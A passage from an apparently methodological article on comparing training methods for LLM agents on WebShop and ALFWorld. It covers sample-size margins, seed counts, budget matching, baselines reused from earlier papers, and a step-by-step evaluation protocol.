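| 1,000 | ±3.1 points |

Verma recommends 500 tasks for choosing a checkpoint and says this is enough to detect a difference of 5 points. That is slightly optimistic if researchers treat the two scores as independent, because the margin for the difference is then $\sqrt{2}$ times the margin for a single score, or 6.2 points.

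Researchers can reduce this margin by testing both agents on the same tasks and comparing the results task by task. The margin for the difference is then about $1.96\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the share of tasks that exactly one of the agents solves and $n$ is the number of tasks. If $d$ is 20%, the margin is 3.9 points with 500 tasks and 7.6 points with ALFWorld's 134 unseen tasks. IPR led ETO by 2.3 points on those 134 tasks, and reducing the margin to 2.3 points would take about 1,450 tasks.

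More tasks give a better measurement of one trained agent, but they don't show whether the training method would do as well with another random seed. Verma gives a formula for the number of training runs per method:

$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2\, \frac{2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation across runs with different seeds, and $\Delta$ is the true difference between the methods. With that many runs, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

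| True difference | Runs per method if σ is 5 points | Runs per method if σ is 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 | 3 |
| 3 points | 44 | 7 |
| 2 points | 99 | 16 |

Verma uses a $\sigma$ of 5 points. In the debate experiments of Samanta and colleagues, $\sigma$ was at most 2.3 points after one round of DPO. It could be larger after several rounds, because each run then trains on data from its own earlier agents. Running a five-round loop 99 times for every method is impractical, so researchers should treat a 2-point lead from one run as a reason to investigate further. A 37-point gap would be convincing from one run per method even if $\sigma$ were 5 points.

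### Matching the budgets

Two methods can train for the same number of rounds but do very different amounts of work. In a WebShop round, ETO makes 1,938 attempts. IPR explores from every step of its 1,624 expert trajectories and samples five continuations for each action it compares. With about five actions per trajectory, IPR could make roughly 80,000 partial attempts in the first round, about 40 times as many as ETO.

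Training time differs much less, since three rounds of IPR took only about twice as long as ETO. A simulated shop can run thousands of short attempts in parallel. On a live website, where each attempt is slow and may have real consequences, the number of attempts would matter far more than the hours of computation.

Training time also affects which method looks better. After two rounds and about 3.5 hours, IPR still scored lower on WebShop than ETO did after 2.5 hours, so a tight limit on training time would favour ETO.

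Jin and colleagues gave every method the same number of updates and the same batch size in each round, so the last-round scores compare methods after equal amounts of training. The best-round scores follow different amounts, because OEL peaked after 960 attempts and OEL with ReSAIL peaked after 2,880. This doesn't disadvantage OEL, since more training made it worse, but the 11.7-point gap between their best scores combines ReSAIL's benefit in a single round with the further gains it allows in two more. After 960 attempts each, the gap is 4.1 points.

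Researchers can also compare methods by counting the attempts each one needs to reach a given score. On these ALFWorld tasks, OEL and SDPO both passed 65% after 960 attempts. GRPO needed 1,920, and RFT and EPD did not reach 65% in three rounds. With ReSAIL, both OEL and SDPO passed 70% after 960 attempts, while no method without it passed 70%. Researchers should set the target before they see the scores, since moving it by a few points can change how the methods rank. A method can also pass the target on a single lucky test, so it is safer to count only targets that the agent reaches on average over several seeds.

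### Baselines copied from earlier papers

A comparison also needs both methods to have the same starting point. *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement* lists scores for cloning, PPO, RFT and ETO in WebShop and on the two ALFWorld test sets. Eleven of these 12 scores match those of Song and colleagues to the decimal. The exception is the cloned agent's WebShop score, which is 60.2 in this paper and 63.1 in Song and colleagues' paper.

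The IPR researchers almost certainly didn't retrain these baselines on IPR's smaller training sets, because new training runs would almost never reproduce 11 scores exactly. The two papers share two authors, who may have reused the scores or the trained agents.

Copying ETO's score could have made IPR's lead look larger or smaller. ETO's WebShop score of 67.4 is 4.3 points above the cloned agent it started from and 7.2 points above the weaker cloned agent that IPR started from. If ETO had started from IPR's cloned agent and gained the same 4.3 points, it would have scored 64.5, and IPR's lead would have been 6.8 points instead of 3.9. But a weaker starting agent also makes more mistakes to learn from, so ETO might have gained more. Only rerunning ETO from IPR's cloned agent could show how large the lead would be.

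Even rerunning an evaluation can mislead if the test conditions change. Verma compared a trained 14-billion-parameter model with its starting model. The trained model scored 16.7 points higher when both answered directly with their most likely tokens, but 23.6 points lower when both could reason at length first. Verma also reports two evaluations of the same search agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, with average scores of 30.8% and 23.1%. The cause of the difference is still unknown, but possible causes include the description of the search tool, the way the script extracts answers and the state of the search index. The agent scored higher than the other versions in both evaluations, so the ranking was more reliable than the scores.

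### A protocol for comparing two methods

The numbers below are for WebShop, which has enough unused requests for separate validation and test sets.

1. **Write down the plan.** Before training, fix the metric, the number of rounds, the attempts per round and the rule for choosing a round. Five rounds would be enough to include the peaks that ETO and IPR reached.
2. **Set tasks aside.** Keep 500 requests for validation and 2,000 for the test, none of them from the training set.
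3. **Start from the same agent.** Train one cloned agent per random seed and give a copy to each method. Rerun the baselines with the same demonstrations, prompts and scoring script, and try the same number of settings for each method, comparing them on validation tasks only.
4. **Finish every round.** Use at least three seeds, and more if the difference is likely to be below 5 points. Continue even if scores fall, because the decline is part of the result.
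5. **Keep records.** After each round, save the agent and its result on every validation task. Log the attempts, updates, GPU-hours and any queries to a stronger model.
6. **Choose, then test.** Pick each run's round by its validation score. Only then run the test, on every saved agent so that the whole curve is available.
7. **Report more than one number.** Give the test score of the chosen round as the main result, with the last round and the full curve beside it. Compare the methods task by task, show the spread between seeds, and plot the scores against attempts and GPU-hours as well as rounds.
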